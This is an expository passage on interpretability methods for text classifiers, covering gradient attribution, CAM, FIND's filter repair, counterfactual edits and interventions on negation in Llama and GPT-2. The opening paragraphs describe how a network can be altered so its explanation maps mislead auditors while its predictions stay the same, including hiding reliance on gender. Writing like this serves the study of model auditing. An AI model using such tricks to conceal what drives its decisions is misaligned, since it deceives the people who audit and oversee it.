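Accuracy was 92.7% for the original classifier and 92.8% and 92.2% for the merged ones, and 99% of the predictions stayed the same. Integrated gradients remained reliable because steep rises and falls largely cancel along its path. It was less reliable when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, and the first word then ranked highest in 47.8% of sentences.

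The trick can hide a classifier's reliance on gender. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data in which gender was a strong cue. Before the merger, gender pronouns had gradient scores 15% above the average token's. After the researchers merged in the facade they had used for the sentiment classifier, the pronouns' scores were 56% below the average.

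The tests didn't include CAM-type methods, although Wang and colleagues cite an earlier paper that manipulated Grad-CAM on images. AttCAT and Contrast-CAT multiply vectors by gradients, so they are probably vulnerable. The original CAM formula uses no gradients, but someone with access to the network could still make its map misleading. Suppose the text has blanks at both ends, and each embedding includes a number that is 1 for words and 0 for blanks. A filter two positions wide can then output 100 only where a blank comes before a word, and a second filter can output 100 only where a blank comes after a word. Each pattern occurs exactly once in every text. With output weights of 1 and −1, the two filters' contributions cancel, so every prediction stays the same. However, the map now shows 100 at the start of the review and −100 at the end, with the same total as before.

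Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces classifiers like this. But an auditor who has reason to distrust the developer can't rely on a single map. Wang and colleagues recommend combining methods that are as different as possible. LIME, for example, uses only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect it, but other researchers have found other ways to fool it.

### Finding a classifier's faults

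Explanations can still be useful despite these results. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) used them to repair text CNNs. Their networks had 30 filters, each two to four words wide, with max pooling and a linear output. For each filter, they collected the n-grams it had picked out across the training texts and displayed them as a word cloud, with larger type for higher values. Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it suggested. If the majority disagreed with the filter's output weights, the researchers disabled the filter and retrained the output layer.

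One network classified newsgroup posts as Christianity or atheism. Its filters for atheism had learned to detect people's names, such as Keith and Gregg, who presumably posted often in that group. After the researchers disabled about 14 of the 30 filters, average F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects. The network had evidently relied on features that helped only with the original posts, which is much the same fault as depending on a director's name.

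The method also reduced gender bias in a classifier for biographies of surgeons and nurses, but it made a detector of abusive tweets more biased. One measure of the difference in false alarms between tweets about men and women rose from 0.232 to 0.303. Many of the detector's filters responded to abusive phrases about women, and the workers had kept these filters because the phrases did look abusive. Bias fell below its original level only when a single annotator disabled every filter that involved words for men or women, which also made the detector somewhat less accurate.

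Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) are much less optimistic. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they trained image classifiers to depend on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands, and tested four gradient-based methods. When the classifier relied on the tag, the maps resembled an ideal map of the tag, with similarities from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from a classifier that didn't use the tag also resembled the ideal map, though less closely (0.46 to 0.61). A developer could therefore see the tag highlighted and wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on it.

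They also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. For the classifiers that relied on such a cue, the median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
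| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but a median of 3 is not a clear rejection. Only people who were given both a warning and scores for named concepts tended to reject the faulty classifier.

The difference from FIND may be partly due to what people saw. A heat map of a review that doesn't mention the director can't highlight the director's name, even if the classifier relies heavily on it in other reviews. A word cloud collects the strongest matches from the whole training set, so a name can appear in it even if nobody suspected it beforehand. Words are also easier to recognise than many visual cues. Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps worked badly when the cue was a blurred background. A text classifier could similarly depend on a review's length or tone, which no single word represents.

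Attribution is more useful to a developer who already suspects a particular name. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that it can confirm reliance on a visible cue if one already suspects it, and they advise computing the scores on inputs that contain the cue, for the class it favours. Because of the false alarms, the developer still needs to check such a map against the classifier's behaviour. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion about unknown cues and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect them.

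### Edited reviews

In natural reviews, the director's name and the reviewer's opinion may go together so consistently that nobody can separate their effects. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem for sentiment and topic, whose effects no analysis of the data can distinguish if the two always change together. Editing a review solves this by reversing the opinion while leaving the name, the topic and most of the wording unchanged.

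The most informative design changes the name as well. Suppose the developer writes four versions of the review and records how far the positive logit exceeds the negative one:

| | "a masterpiece" | "a bore" |
|---|---|---|
| Famous director | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Unknown director | 1.4 | −0.8 |

"Masterpiece" adds 2.2 to the positive score and the director's name adds 1.2, so a map that ranks "masterpiece" above the name is correct. But because of the name, the classifier also labels a review positive when it calls the famous director's work a "bore". A developer could not detect this problem from a map of the original review, where the name and the opinion both raise the positive score.

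Four versions of the text can also show whether two words interact. For "not good", the interaction is the logit with both words, minus the logits with each word alone, plus the logit with neither. It is 0 for the adding classifier, 4 for the one with the bonus and −3 for $2g-3gn$.

An edit can change a prediction without changing the sentiment of the sentence. Wang and colleagues applied HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose replacement words, to their original BERT sentiment classifier. Replacing a single token changed the predicted label of 31.7% of the SST sentences, so those predictions did depend on the replaced tokens. But HotFlip searches for replacements that change the prediction, whether or not they change the opinion. In "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis", it replaced "solid" with "outright", which a reader would hardly take as a complaint. Such edits show that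 a prediction is fragile, but edits made by a person can test whether the label follows the meaning of the sentence.

Researchers also have to decide how to score the edited pairs. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the Zhou and colleagues who introduced CAM) made 648 pairs of factual prompts that differ only by a negation, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Llama-3.1 preferred the correct answer for 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones, yet adding the negation moved the logits in the right direction in 97.4% of the pairs. Reporting only the accuracy on negated prompts or only the direction of the logit change could therefore make the model seem either to ignore negation or to handle it almost perfectly.

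A logit change in the right direction also doesn't identify the mechanism. Adding "not" to "good" lowers the logit in the adding classifier and in both reversing ones, so pairs with "bad" are more informative.

### Tests over many reviews

Testing a claim about a kind of word requires texts that differ only in those words. For example, the developer could replace the director's name in every review that has one, then report the average change in the logit difference and the share of predicted labels that change. Replacing other names, such as those of characters, would show how much of the effect comes from swapping any name at all.

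Another approach is to test the classifier on data where the suspected cue no longer helps. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did this with a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews of clothes. They disabled six filters based on the crowd workers' answers. One responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often occurred in praise from parents but express no opinion. Accuracy on clothes fell slightly, from 86.2% to 85.6%, but it rose from 68.7% to 69.7% on music reviews and from 79.2% to 79.7% on a mixture of products. Both gains were statistically significant.

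This fits the claim that the classifier relied on cues specific to clothes, but the effects are small and come from disabling six filters together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of "my 3 year old". The experiment also didn't compare these filters with six chosen at random, so disabling any filters and retraining the output layer might have produced part of the gain.

### Interventions inside the network

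Disabling a filter is also an intervention on the network's internal values. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on only 500 Yelp reviews, which left some filters much better than others. They ranked the 30 filters by how well the crowd workers' reading of the word clouds matched the output weights, then disabled ten or twenty at a time.

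| Filters disabled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| Ten rated highest | 66.0% |
| Ten in the middle | 69.5% |
| Ten rated lowest | 74.2% |
| Twenty rated highest | 57.0% |

This is the order we would expect if people had understood the filters. The gain from disabling the lowest-rated ten is less certain because it is smaller than the variation between the three training runs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a recurrent network, disabling the middle ten features did more damage than disabling the top ten. They suspect that their word clouds didn't describe those features accurately.

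Because the output layer was retrained, the numbers measure how well a classifier can do without certain filters after its other weights have adjusted. Measuring how much the original classifier relied on a filter would require setting that filter's value to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. Exchanging the sentiment direction in a generative model was a more direct intervention of this kind, and it changed up to half of the model's answers.

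To support a claim about reasoning, an intervention has to distinguish between rival mechanisms. Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a language model might process "not gas". It could suppress words related to gas, or construct a representation of the whole phrase that promotes "solid" and "liquid". In Llama-3.1 and Mistral, they blocked attention in selected layers and traced which parts of the model affected the answer. They found that attention first carries "not" to the position of the negated word. Middle layers then pass a combined representation to the end of the prompt. In more than 80% of the examples, the outputs of these layers promoted words that fit the negated phrase. The models also suppressed the negated concept, but to a lesser extent.

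The same experiments explain many of the wrong answers. Attention in later layers promoted words associated with the negated concept, as if the "not" weren't there. Blocking that attention raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%, though this may slightly overstate the gain because it is the result for the best choice of layer. A word map of the final answer would combine the mechanism that handles negation with the one that works against it, and give "not" a single score.

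These findings may not hold for sentiment. In a factual prompt, "not" by itself doesn't indicate the answer, so the model has to combine it with another word. In a review, "not" may be weak evidence of a complaint on its own, and a classifier that simply lowers the sentiment score for it would classify "not good" correctly.

Results can even reverse between two sets of texts. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) identified attention heads in the fourth to sixth layers of a small GPT-2 model that seemed responsible for negation. Disabling them made the model less sensitive to negation in sentences built from templates, but slightly more sensitive in natural text. A researcher testing only the templates would have concluded that GPT-2 needs these heads to process negation.
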